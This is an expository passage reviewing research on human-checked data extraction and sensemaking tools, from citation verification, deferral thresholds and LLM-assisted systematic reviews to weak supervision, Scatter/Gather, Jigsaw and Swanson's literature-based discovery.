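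A person can ask the model which sentences it used and check only those. Lin and colleagues tested such citations by giving the same model only the cited sentences and asking the question again. GPT-4o mini reached its original answer only 65% of the time, GPT-4o 74% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. When a citation fails this test, the person may have to check the full document.

The program BLIP quickly narrows the text to a small part that still gives the original answer, then trims it until removing any further sentence would change the answer. Removing sentences one at a time from the full text would reach a similar result, but on documents of about 9,000 tokens (word fragments) it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP costs about as much as asking the question.

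Passing the test means that the passage leads the model to the same answer, which may still be wrong. Short excerpts make checking faster, but they can leave out context that would change the checker's answer. Butcher and colleagues' checkers made five mistakes in 260 validations of the murder cases, all because of misleading excerpts. In one, a judge had written that there was no lack of premeditation that would count in the defendant's favour, and the checker chose "not premeditated". The excerpt left out the judge's further statement that there was no significant planning that would count against the defendant either.

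A quotation can also be genuine without supporting the fact beside it. In its developers' tests, *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system that extracts data from research papers, produced values that matched the reference data and had at least one quoted excerpt that really appeared in the paper 70% to 71% of the time, against 53% to 56% for a single prompt to the same models. Finding the excerpt in the paper shows that the model did not invent it, but someone still has to check that it supports the value.

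### When to act, ask or stay silent

A person does not have to check every fact. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for when a program should act by itself. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

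Suppose the user gains B from an action they wanted and loses H from one they didn't, both compared with the program doing nothing. If p is the probability that they want the action, the expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)H, so the program should act if p is greater than H / (H + B). If opening the calendar saves 30 seconds when the user wants it and wastes 10 when they don't, the threshold is 10 / 40, or 25%. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted interruption wastes 30 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%.

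The program can also ask. An unnecessary question usually annoys the user less than an unnecessary action, but asking before a wanted action is slower than just acting. The program therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Horvitz also wanted programs to do less when their inferences were uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

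The investigator can use the same reasoning to decide which rows to check. Suppose that a wrong row in the table eventually wastes 20 minutes and a check takes one. If a row has probability p of being right, accepting it automatically wastes 20(1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than one minute only if p is above 95%. If a check that finds an error also leads to a five-minute repair, the threshold falls to about 93%. Passing the less certain rows to a person is called deferral. If a missed payment also wastes 20 minutes, the program should show the investigator every candidate with more than a 5% chance of being right.

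These thresholds work only if the program's confidence is calibrated, so that rows it rates at 95% are right 95% of the time. Butcher and colleagues tried deferral on the murder cases, sending the least confident answers to a person first. Saving 40% of the person's time lowered precision by about 20% and recall by 10%, which is a bad tradeoff for researchers who need nearly perfect data.

Disagreement between programs can take the place of a confidence score. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 133-column table about trials of prostate cancer treatments. One agent, a language model assigned part of the task, reads the whole publication, including images of the pages. Another searches for relevant pages and reads only their text. A third extracts the data itself before it sees the other two answers and settles on a value. A separate checker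 then reads the cited page and answers the question independently, so that it does not approve a number just because it appears there.

A person reviews a cell if the first two agents disagree or the checker cannot reproduce the value. These cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Correcting every error in them would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while checking the same number of cells at random would raise it to 93.0%. These calculations assume a perfect reviewer, and no trial has measured what real reviewers would achieve.

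If the person also reviewed the cells that both agents had left empty, accuracy would rise to 98.0%, but they would be checking 63% of the table. About a third of the errors were in those empty cells, and about a quarter were in cells with no sign of a problem. The agents all run on the same language model, so they may well share some of its mistakes.

### Data extraction for systematic reviews

Researchers have run most of the recent tests of checked extraction on systematic reviews, where reviewers screen studies and then copy data from each included study into a table. The traditional safeguard against mistakes is to involve a second person. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026).

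As in document review, however, people are an imperfect standard for judging machines. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) took its reference data from a review of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. The pairs of reviewers who extracted that data agreed only 74% of the time on average.

Language models working alone now get most of the data right. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT or the research tool Elicit could replace one of two human extractors. On 30 articles from three reviews, both had precision and recall of about 90%, measured against data that two people had extracted. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that all the models it tested had high precision but poor recall, because they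 left out key information. Prompts customised for the task raised recall by up to 15%.

In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude took 89 seconds per trial, not counting any checking, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for a person. It made 98 errors in 1,873 items, or about 5%. Of these errors, 79 were in items about numbers of participants, often because Claude failed to work out a figure that the article gave only indirectly. A reviewer who knew this could check those items first.

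The largest test of a model and a person working together is reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). The study compared data extracted by Claude and verified by a person with data extracted entirely by people. It ran within six systematic reviews that were already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. Judges who did not know which method had produced an answer settled the differences.

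| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. The gain in accuracy is small, so the main benefit is speed. With both methods, false entries were very rare and missed items were the most common error. Gartlehner's team used Claude versions from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may leave less to correct.

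A smaller randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. Five experienced reviewers processed papers on mpox, a viral disease, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3 model. Over 20 tasks, the average time was 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3 minutes faster to 1.5 minutes slower. All the answers in both groups were accurate, so the trial could not show whether the summaries affected quality.

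The trial was also a hard test for the model. As in the curation experiments, the model's help could shorten only part of the job, because the reviewers had to assess each paper and propose a clinical action without it. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, about half the length of the average paper in the trial.

The protocol that describes Cochrane's rule is for a larger study, which will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human verifier with a human-only team on 100 trials of treatments for children. It will also test whether the model can find its own mistakes. Guidelines are starting to set the amount of checking by the kind of data. *ARISMA* (2026) treats descriptive fields, such as a study's country, as lower-risk and lets AI fill them in subject to verification. It requires a person to verify the numbers and interpretive categories that feed into a review's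 conclusions. Claude's trouble with participant numbers supports this division.

### Should the program be cautious or thorough?

Most extraction programs can be set to propose only high-confidence facts, which raises precision, or to propose more, which raises recall. In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) argue for precision when people validate the output. Their system converts scanned flowcharts for repairing factory equipment into searchable data. It looks for arrowheads and traces each line back to the box where it starts, and it proposes no connection without an arrowhead. On seven test diagrams it found 99% of the boxes. Of the connections it proposed, 85.5% were right, but it found only 54.6% of those in the diagrams.

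They consider this a good profile for human validation because people tend to accept plausible wrong answers without enough checking (automation bias). They argue that people notice missing facts more easily, so a validator should receive a reliable but incomplete set of facts and extend it. They have not yet tested this with human validators. Some of the research they cite points the other way, since training made people less likely to wrongly accept an output but did little to reduce errors of omission.

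The argument is strongest for flowcharts, where a box with no arrow leading to it shows that something is missing. An empty cell in a table of clinical trials is also visible, but someone has to check the paper to learn whether it should be empty. If the program misses a payment in 10,000 documents, there is no gap in the investigator's table.

Alex and colleagues compared cautious and thorough output with one curator, who processed five papers with the cautious output and five with the thorough output. On names, the cautious output had 89% precision and 43% recall, while the thorough output had 51% precision and 79% recall. The curator rated the thorough output higher on every question. She skim-read papers, and the marks helped her spot things she would otherwise have missed. Alex and colleagues thought a more meticulous reader might prefer the cautious version.

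Suppose the investigator can choose between a cautious program that proposes 100 rows, 90 of them right, and a thorough one that proposes 320, 160 of them right. If each row takes a minute to check, the thorough program takes 220 more minutes of checking and yields 70 more payments. That is about three minutes per additional payment, compared with four minutes to write a row by hand.

This assumes that the investigator rejects every wrong row. If the investigator accepts 5% of them, the thorough program leaves eight wrong rows in the table and the cautious one leaves at most one. If the investigator clicks "accept" out of habit and lets half of them through, the thorough program leaves 80 wrong rows, a third of the whole table, while the cautious one leaves five.

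## How can people teach a program what to extract?

Suppose 40 invoices from one supplier give amounts in euros, and the program enters them all as dollars. An investigator who checks every row will make the same correction 40 times. It would be better to make it once, in a way that changes how the program handles the other 39. The investigator then corrects the method instead of each output, which can save a lot of work, but one misjudgement can also spoil many rows.

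### Corrections that spread

*Interactive Information Extraction with Constrained Conditional Random Fields* (Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that fills in an address book from pasted text, such as an e-mail signature. The program labels each word with one of 25 fields, such as first name, surname or postcode. Because neighbouring labels affect each other, it scores whole sequences of labels and chooses the one with the highest score.

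Take a man called Stanley Charles, whose e-mail gives his surname first. With made-up scores, the program might rate the possible labels for "Charles Stanley" like this:

| Charles | Stanley | Score for the words | Score for the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Surname | 3 + 2 | 2 | 7 |
| First name | First name | 3 + 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Surname | First name | 1 + 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surname | Surname | 1 + 2 | 0 | 3 |

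The program chooses the top line, which is wrong. When the user moves "Charles" to the surname box, the program searches again among the sequences that agree with the correction. Only the last two lines remain, and the better one makes "Stanley" the first name, so the user doesn't have to fix that box too. Kristjansson and colleagues call this correction propagation.

The same scores also measure the program's confidence. A sequence's probability is proportional to e raised to its total, which gives the top line 83%. The program can highlight the fields with the lowest probabilities so that the user can check them first. In 226 of the 276 test records that contained an error, the field with the lowest probability was wrong.

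In these tests with simulated users, typing a record by hand took 6.31 actions on average, correcting the program's output took 0.73, and correcting it with propagation took 0.63. Nearly all the reduction in actions came from the first extraction. Propagation mattered more in records with at least two wrong fields, where fixing one field removed 23% of the errors in the other fields. These figures leave out the time spent finding errors.

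The user can check every field against the text, but a correction applies only to that record. The scores stay the same, so the program will make the same mistake with the next surname-first signature. The new search can also change a field that was right, so the user has to recheck fields.

*ReforMe* (Khanal, Kong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole collections of scanned documents. A user repairs one table cell or types an instruction such as "Restore truncated text", and a language model applies the repair to similar parts of other pages. In a trial with 12 people, this made correction more efficient and reduced repetitive work. In earlier interviews, people worried about unintended changes to tables of numbers, so the system shows the old and new versions and lets the user undo a change. Someone still has to review the changes, because a repair that the model applies wrongly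 could be repeated throughout the collection.

### Rules that people can read and edit

A person can also state the correction as a rule, such as "this supplier's invoices are in euros". Anyone can read the rule and object to it. It is hard to think of enough rules, but a program can help by proposing them.

*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, RulesLearner. The task was to find contract sentences about communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically". A neural network learned 188 rules from 28,174 labelled sentences in IBM's procurement contracts. A sentence matches a rule when it meets all of the rule's conditions on grammar and vocabulary.

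A rule might require a verb from a list that includes "notify" and "transmit", and also require the sentence to state an obligation. This rule would miss the example, which only gives permission. The user can drop the second condition and immediately see how precision and recall change and which extra sentences match. Approved rules go into a collection, and a sentence counts as relevant if it matches any of them.

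Four IBM data scientists each spent about 30 minutes on this and kept between five and eight rules. The test used 1,259 sentences from other companies' contracts. The table combines results from that study and from *HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019), which describes essentially the same system under another name.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 188 learned rules, with weights | 0.67 |
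| Expert with over ten years' experience, writing rules from scratch | 0.56 |
| All four users' rules combined | 0.55 |
| Neural network classifying sentences directly | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| The best learned rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| One user's rules, on average | 0.32 |
| Engineer as experienced as the users, writing rules from scratch | 0.22 |

The 188 unedited rules scored higher than any user's set and higher than the four users' sets combined, though Yang and colleagues emphasise that the combined set beat the neural network. The unedited rules are hard to interpret because they are weighted, and a sentence's score can depend on many of them at once. The users gave up accuracy for a set that a person could read. Combining their work added little, since one user alone scored as high (0.55) as all four together. With only four users and one task, the ranking could easily change.

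The lowest-scoring user's rules scored 0.78 on the IBM contracts and 0.11 on the others. She could inspect every rule, but the figures and example sentences on her screen all came from IBM contracts, so nothing on it would have warned her that the rules did badly elsewhere. Engineers the team interviewed also said that wrong matches were fairly easy to fix, while missing ones were hard because "you don't necessarily know what to look for". Blair and Maron's searchers had the same problem because people used many names for one accident.

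### Rules that vote

Rules that are unreliable individually can still be useful together. In *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), users write labelling functions, short programs that read a piece of text and return yes, no or nothing. One checks whether the word "causes" appears between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. Snorkel combines the outputs into labels and trains a classifier on them. This is called weak supervision because the classifier learns from many unreliable labels instead of a smaller number of careful ones.

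Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is from how often the rules agree, without knowing any correct answers. Suppose an investigator uses three rules to label whether a sentence reports a payment that really happened. Rule A looks for a matching entry in the bank statements, rule B for the word "paid", and rule C for an invoice number. They are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, but the investigator doesn't know this. Suppose also that the rules always give an answer and make their mistakes independently.

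Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, they agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the sentences. Doubling this and subtracting one gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The investigator can simply count the agreements:

| Rules | Share of sentences on which they agree | Twice the share, minus one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66% | 0.32 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.16 |
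| B and C | 54% | 0.08 |

Multiplying the first two results and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² for rule A. That is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and rule A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 70% for B and 60% for C. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make all three rules worse than guessing, so the method assumes that most rules are better than guessing. Snorkel uses the same information but fits a more general statistical model that allows rules to abstain.

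Suppose A answers yes and the other two answer no. A majority vote would give no, but A's answer favours yes by 9 to 1, while B's favours no by 7 to 3 and C's by 6 to 4. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are 9 to 3.5 in favour of yes, or 72%. The classifier learns from that probability, so doubtful labels count for less.

The classifier can also find things that no rule covers. In one medical sentence, a patient had developed a muscle disease after taking magnesium. None of the 33 rules for that task applied to the sentence, but the classifier correctly identified the link. Its F1 on the task was 45.3 (out of 100), against 47.3 for a classifier trained on hand-made labels.

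The arithmetic goes wrong if rules copy one another. Suppose the investigator replaces C with a new version of B that always gives the same answer. The estimated accuracy is then 100% for B and C and only 66% for A, so A, the best rule, is overruled whenever it disagrees with them. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which five identical rules that are right half the time appear perfect, and five independent rules that are right 99% of the time appear no better than a coin toss. Snorkel therefore looks for rules that depend on one another and adjusts for them, though on one task adjusting for too many dependencies made the results worse.

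A Snorkel user can read every rule and its estimated accuracy. But the final classifier is a neural network, so the user might not be able to trace a wrong row in the payments table to any rule.

### Instructions for a language model

Writing a labelling function takes some programming, but a user can give a language model a rule in ordinary sentences. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the user sets up a pipeline, a series of operations that each have an instruction and a schema, which lists the fields every answer must contain. In the paper's example, journalists are looking for misconduct in police records. One operation lists the officers in each record and what they did, another identifies "Officer Smith" and "J. Smith" as the same person, and a third writes a summary for each officer.

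The records can run to hundreds of pages, and language models miss things in long documents. DocETL therefore rewrites the pipeline, for example by splitting each record into pieces and giving the model each piece with its neighbours as context. A language model writes questions for checking the results, such as whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct, and uses them to compare versions of the pipeline on sample documents. On four tasks, the chosen pipelines were 21% to 80% more accurate than carefully built alternatives. The user doesn't have to check any examples, but if the models that extract and judge apply the same wrong definition of "misconduct", nobody may notice.

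Users can read the instructions they give a language model but cannot tell from them what the model will do. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a language model to score records such as CVs and essays. Small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects. One participant complained of getting a different spread of scores from the same prompt, and another wanted a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5.

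Their own system, Attune, compares records in pairs, scores them from the comparisons, then derives criteria and rules that the user can edit. Like RulesLearner, it produces readable rules, but a language model proposes them. Eight professionals who tried Attune quickly came to trust its criteria, but that does not show that the criteria were right.

### Finding out what to ask for

All these methods assume that people know what they want, but often they don't until they see some results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading the output of language models, found that participants needed criteria to grade the output, but had to grade some of it to discover their criteria. It calls the resulting changes in their criteria "criteria drift". One participant gave an answer a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, so the grade didn't show what the participant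 thought of the answer.

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes an interface designed to address this difficulty. The user runs a DocETL pipeline on a few documents and attaches notes to the results. A language model then uses the notes to revise the instruction and shows what it changed. In a study, all ten participants started by writing an instruction instead of reading the documents. One asked whether patients trusted their doctors, and the model answered yes for every conversation. The participant switched to a five-point scale, then compared high and low scores to find signs of distrust. Another participant, a doctor, noticed that a few results included the patient's medical history, found it useful and added it to the instruction.

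This is close to the help with formulating problems that Licklider wanted, but some of the changes may be reactions to the particular outputs people happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after looking at outputs, and asks how much of this was real drift rather than such a reaction. If the investigator's first ten documents happen to be consultancy invoices, the revised instruction may suit consultancy invoices and miss cash payments. Testing each revision on documents that weren't used to write it would reveal some of these mistakes.

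A program can also ask questions before it extracts anything. For *Schematize*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2026) asked seven Polish legal experts to write down what they would want to learn from court judgments on three subjects, such as medical errors. A language model then judged how many of these questions a proposed schema could answer. With GPT-5.4, a schema based on a one-line request covered 36% of them. Adding a researcher's answers to a few clarifying questions raised this to 64%, and the full system, which also tests the schema on real judgments, reached 79%.

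The experts had read the same clarifying questions and answers before writing their own questions, so some of the improvement from 36% to 64% was to be expected. Nobody compared the model's verdicts with human ones. The experts' lists covered only 54% of each other's questions on average, which suggests there is no single correct schema for a program to find.

Even the choice of what a row represents depends on the question. Levy, Habba and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScheMatiQ* that the same court decisions need one row per judge for some questions and one per ruling for others. Their system proposes the row type, the columns and then the values, with the supporting text beside each value, and the user can change any of these proposals. For each of three kinds of fact in 89 immigration decisions, at least 97% of the values it extracted were correct, and it found at least 91% of the values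 it should have. The investigator faces the same choice, since a table with one row per payment answers different questions from a table with one row per company.

### When is teaching worth the time?

Ratner and colleagues compared writing rules, called labelling functions, with labelling by hand. Fourteen researchers who could program in Python spent a day on Snorkel, including two and a half hours writing labelling functions to find married couples in news articles. Their classifiers had an average F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for classifiers trained on seven hours of hand-made labels. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so the result depended heavily on who wrote the rules. Only about 8% of the examples were real couples, and active learning, which picks more useful examples to label, might have helped the labellers.

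At that study's rate of ten seconds a label, a person can produce about 2,500 labels in seven hours. Someone who needs to sort 2,000 sentences once should sort them by hand. Rules make more sense when there are many more sentences or the definition is likely to change, because a person can edit a rule in minutes but would have to revisit every label.

An instruction to a language model takes minutes to write, so most of the time goes into checking its results. If an investigator revises it six times and checks 50 rows after each revision, at a minute a row, the checking takes five hours. The investigator could write 75 rows by hand in that time, at four minutes each, so with only 60 payments to record it would be quicker to do without the program. With 3,000 payments, the revisions save as much time as they take if they let the investigator skip 300 checks or avoid 60 five-minute repairs.

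## How can software help readers make sense of many documents and form hypotheses?

The investigator with a complete table of 3,000 payments still has to work out why the company made them. The explanation may depend on an e-mail, a tender notice and a bank record that nobody has read together. Researchers call building an explanation from such scattered pieces sensemaking. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defined it as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer the questions a task raises. For the investigator, the representation might be a table or a timeline.

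Finding a good representation usually takes several attempts. According to Rojo's lecture slides, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, people enter the data, look for items that don't fit, and use those to find a better representation. For example, if several odd payments turn out to be instalments of one large fee, an investigator needs a column that links payments to contracts.

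In 2005 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, two of Russell's co-authors, made this part of a model of how intelligence analysts work, which has two loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for documents, filter them, read them and extract what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, they develop an explanation and revise it to fit the evidence. They often switch between the two, since a new document can undermine an explanation, and with a new explanation they may go back to search for something they had ignored, such as calendar entries for meetings with officials.

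The model also identifies places where software could help. In the foraging loop, analysts divide their time between finding more documents, narrowing them to a better set, and reading, so a tool that speeds up one of these leaves more time for the others. In the sensemaking loop, people can consider only a few hypotheses at once, and they tend to favour evidence that agrees with the one they already hold (confirmation bias). Software could keep more hypotheses in view and highlight evidence that distinguishes between them.

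Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, calls the diagram of the model "notional", an approximation of what the researchers saw across several analysts. The diagram shows where to look for improvements but not how large they would be. Pirolli later argued that technology should specifically increase the rate at which people make sense of data, according to the National Academies' *Humans and Machines Working Together with Big Data*. By that standard, developers have to test a tool with the people who use it.

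### What goes wrong when analysts have too much to read

Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, watched eight professional analysts work on a subject that was new to them. Each had to give a short briefing on why Europe's Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in June 1996, and on the consequences. The analysts had about 2,000 documents, most of them relevant, and could search by keyword, browse titles and dates, and copy text into an editor. The researchers had identified nine of the documents as especially informative.

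All the analysts worked in much the same way. They searched, added words or dates until the list seemed manageable (22 to 419 documents), opened 4 to 29 of them, and based the briefing on one to four. Some said they should search again for a particular point but didn't. Every analyst missed some of the nine best documents, and one analyst's final list contained none. Titles were little help in choosing documents. "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the best articles, while "Europe: Causes of Ariane 5 Failure" gave the wrong cause.

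| | Four analysts who relied on at least one of the best documents | Four who relied on none |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Average number of documents read | 22 | 7 |
| Inaccurate statements, all briefings together | 0 or 1 | 6 |

(The report's text mentions one inaccurate statement by the more careful group, but its table lists none.) The two groups had similar experience. In an earlier report on the study, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) examined nine other possible explanations for the difference and found little support for them. But the analysts chose how long to spend, so the study cannot separate the effect of reading good documents from the effect of being thorough. One analyst read none of the nine good documents, finished in 27 minutes and made no mistakes.

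Some errors came from reasonable assumptions. One analyst said that insurance would cover the loss, because satellite owners often insure their payloads, but the owners of these satellites had no insurance.

Other errors came from the documents. The rocket reused software from the slower Ariane 4, and one number grew too large for the space the program allowed for it. Both guidance units shut down, and the main computer processed their diagnostic messages as flight data. An article translated from Italian claimed instead that the units had reset themselves in flight. Two analysts read both this article and a correct account. One noticed the contradiction and chose the later, untranslated source. The other was thinking about a different question when he reached the correct account, and repeated the mistake in his briefing. He had decided to stop reading because, judging by the remaining titles,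 "it doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions".

The same analyst reported that the scientific programme that lost its four satellites was over. He had read two articles that pointed that way, both published within about a month of the explosion. Seven months after the explosion, reports said that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Checking a second source can expose careless reporting, but it doesn't help when both sources are out of date.

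The analysts mostly compared the accounts of journalists who had already settled on an explanation, although Patterson and colleagues had expected them to compare several hypotheses with the observations. The researchers therefore wanted software that would point out contradictions, later updates and reports copied from the same source, and show how much of the collection an analyst had looked at.

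### Grouping documents by subject

The analysts could not see what they were excluding when they narrowed a search. Scatter/Gather, which Douglass Cutting, David Karger, Jan Pedersen and John Tukey presented in 1992, lets a reader narrow a collection by subject. The program sorts the documents into a handful of groups by shared vocabulary and describes each group by its typical words and titles. The reader picks one or more groups, and the program combines them and divides the result again, repeating the process until the groups are small enough to read. Unlike ranked document review, it does not require the reader to know already what counts as relevant.

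The program has to be fast, because the reader waits for new groups at every step. Comparing every pair among 5,000 documents takes about 12.5 million comparisons. Buckshot, one of the program's methods, takes about 60,000, or a two-hundredth as many. To form eight groups, it first takes a random sample of √(8 × 5,000) = 200 documents. It compares every pair in the sample, which takes about 20,000 comparisons, and merges the most similar documents until eight groups remain. It then compares each of the 5,000 documents with the eight groups, which takes another 40,000. A different random sample can produce different groups.

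In a 1996 test by Pirolli and three colleagues, people who used Scatter/Gather gained a more coherent picture of what the collection contained. They also gained a richer vocabulary for writing queries, the vocabulary that Blair and Maron's lawyers had lacked. But Scatter/Gather was not a good replacement for keyword search when people only wanted documents on a given question.

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A word's probability in a document is its probability in each topic, multiplied by that topic's share of the document and summed over all topics. If a letter is 70% about consultancy and 30% about travel, and "retainer" makes up 2% of the words in the consultancy topic and none in the travel topic, the word's probability in the letter is 0.7 × 0.02, or 1.4%. The program is given only the words, and searches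 for topics and mixtures that would make them likely.

Topic models may not produce topics that a person can understand. In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues added an unrelated word to the list of a topic's most common words and asked people to spot it. The models that best predicted unseen text sometimes had topics that people found harder to interpret. In interactive versions, an analyst can correct the topics, for instance by telling the program that "retainer" and "consultancy" belong together, and the program recalculates them with that constraint. This helps if the analyst knows the subject, but an analyst who only suspects that two things are connected could build that suspicion into the topics and then take them as evidence for it.

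LLooM (2024), by Michelle Lam, Jeffrey Heer and colleagues, uses a language model to produce categories that need less interpretation than the word lists of a conventional topic model. It summarises a sample of texts in short points, groups similar points, names a concept for each group, and writes a criterion for deciding which texts belong to it. It then scores the texts against the criteria and can repeat the process on texts that fit none of them. On a set of toxic online comments, a conventional topic model produced the list "women, power, female", while LLooM's concepts included "Dismissal of women's concerns". An analyst can read the criterion and the comments and dispute that label.

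In the developers' tests, LLooM's concepts were better than those from topic models and covered more of the data. Researchers who tried it on data they already knew well reported new insights, such as a category of political posts that attacked the other party's positions. In these case studies, the researchers found the concepts useful, but nobody compared their conclusions with those of researchers working without LLooM.

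### Linking people, places and dates

Jigsaw, a system that John Stasko's group at Georgia Tech described in 2007 and 2008, helps analysts find connections that grouping documents by subject would not reveal, such as a consultant and an official attending the same dinner. It extracts names, places, organisations and dates, and treats two of them as connected if they appear in the same document. The analyst sees them in several linked views, such as lists, a network diagram, a calendar and the documents themselves. Selecting the consultant's name in one view highlights the related people and dates in the others.

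The group tested Jigsaw with 16 people, who had 90 minutes to find a hidden threat in 50 short, invented intelligence reports. Four worked on paper, four used a simple program for reading and searching, four had a version that highlighted names, and four had all of Jigsaw. The last group had the highest average score. Scoring answers against a known plot gives better evidence than a questionnaire, but with four people per method, one or two good investigators could account for much of the difference. The 50 short reports were also few enough to read in full, so the test did not cover the situation in which Patterson's analysts struggled, where there were too many documents to read.

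*VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025) adds a language model to this kind of work. Coscia and Endert designed the system over a year with people from the US intelligence community. Analysts drag documents into piles, as many do with paper, and can run any of nine ready-made instructions on a pile, such as summarising the main events or suggesting questions that the documents raise. Analysts can see and change the instructions. A language model also reads the whole collection beforehand and lists facts of the form "John likes Sally", each linked to its source documents. When the model answers a question about a pile, the analyst sees up to five related facts and can open the documents behind them.

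VisPile merges facts that say nearly the same thing and counts the documents that support each one. Coscia and Endert suggest that a fact with more supporting documents may be more trustworthy. Patterson's study shows why this is risky: dozens of newspapers can repeat one agency's mistake, and an early report that the satellite programme was over might have more copies than the later correction. A count of independent sources, with their dates, would be more useful but harder to produce.

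Six professional analysts tried VisPile on 845 news reports about a kidnapping on an invented island. They used it to find and compare groups of documents, and combined its answers with the listed facts to look for hidden connections. Coscia and Endert present this as formative feedback on the design. The feedback does not show whether VisPile helps analysts reach better conclusions or reach them sooner. The prototype used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a newer model might well read the documents better.

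### Keeping several explanations open

Linked views can help someone find a plausible explanation, but they don't make anyone look for alternatives. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to make analysts weigh several explanations in a table. Each column is a hypothesis, each row is a piece of evidence, and the analyst marks whether the two are consistent. The aim is to disprove hypotheses, so the most useful evidence fits some of them and not others.

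Payments that cluster before public tenders fit the hypothesis that the company was bribing officials, but they fit equally well with the hypothesis that it was paying consultants to help write its bids. The investigator therefore can't use the clustering to choose between the two. If the files contain no drafts or advice from the consultants, that counts against the consulting hypothesis, unless the search missed those documents.

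Pirolli's report summarises several tests of the method. In a MITRE study of the paper version, everyone showed confirmation bias, but people who used the table distorted the evidence less, and novices benefited more than experts. In a test at the US standards institute NIST, analysts who tried the software were confident that it would make their work more thorough and wanted to use it again, though this measures their satisfaction rather than the quality of their analysis. When Pirolli's group compared the software with the same exercise done by hand, people using the software considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses.

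The group then built a version for teams. Teams whose members started with different views showed less confirmation bias than teams that started in agreement, but did no better than people working alone. Pirolli attributes this to the effort of coordinating, which seems to have cancelled the advantage of having several viewpoints.

### Joining two literatures

In all these systems, the clues are in a collection somebody has already assembled. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for clues in fields whose researchers did not read each other's work. He used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for what they could learn by combining their results.

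Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* explains, he noticed from article titles that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets, the cells that help blood clot, that stick together. Other articles reported that an acid in fish oil reduces both, so he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on the disease and found that citations did not reveal the connection.

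This became known as the ABC model, where A is fish oil, B is the blood properties, and C is the disease. Some articles connect A with B and others connect B with C, but none connects A with C. The reasoning does not prove that A affects C. Thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than a cause, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Swanson presented his links as unnoticed associations worth investigating.

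A clinical trial soon tested this hypothesis. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Fish oil delayed the narrowing of blood vessels in the cold for patients with the primary form, which occurs without an underlying disease, but not for those with the secondary form. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial supports the hypothesis, but it was small and did not establish that fish oil helped by thinning the blood.

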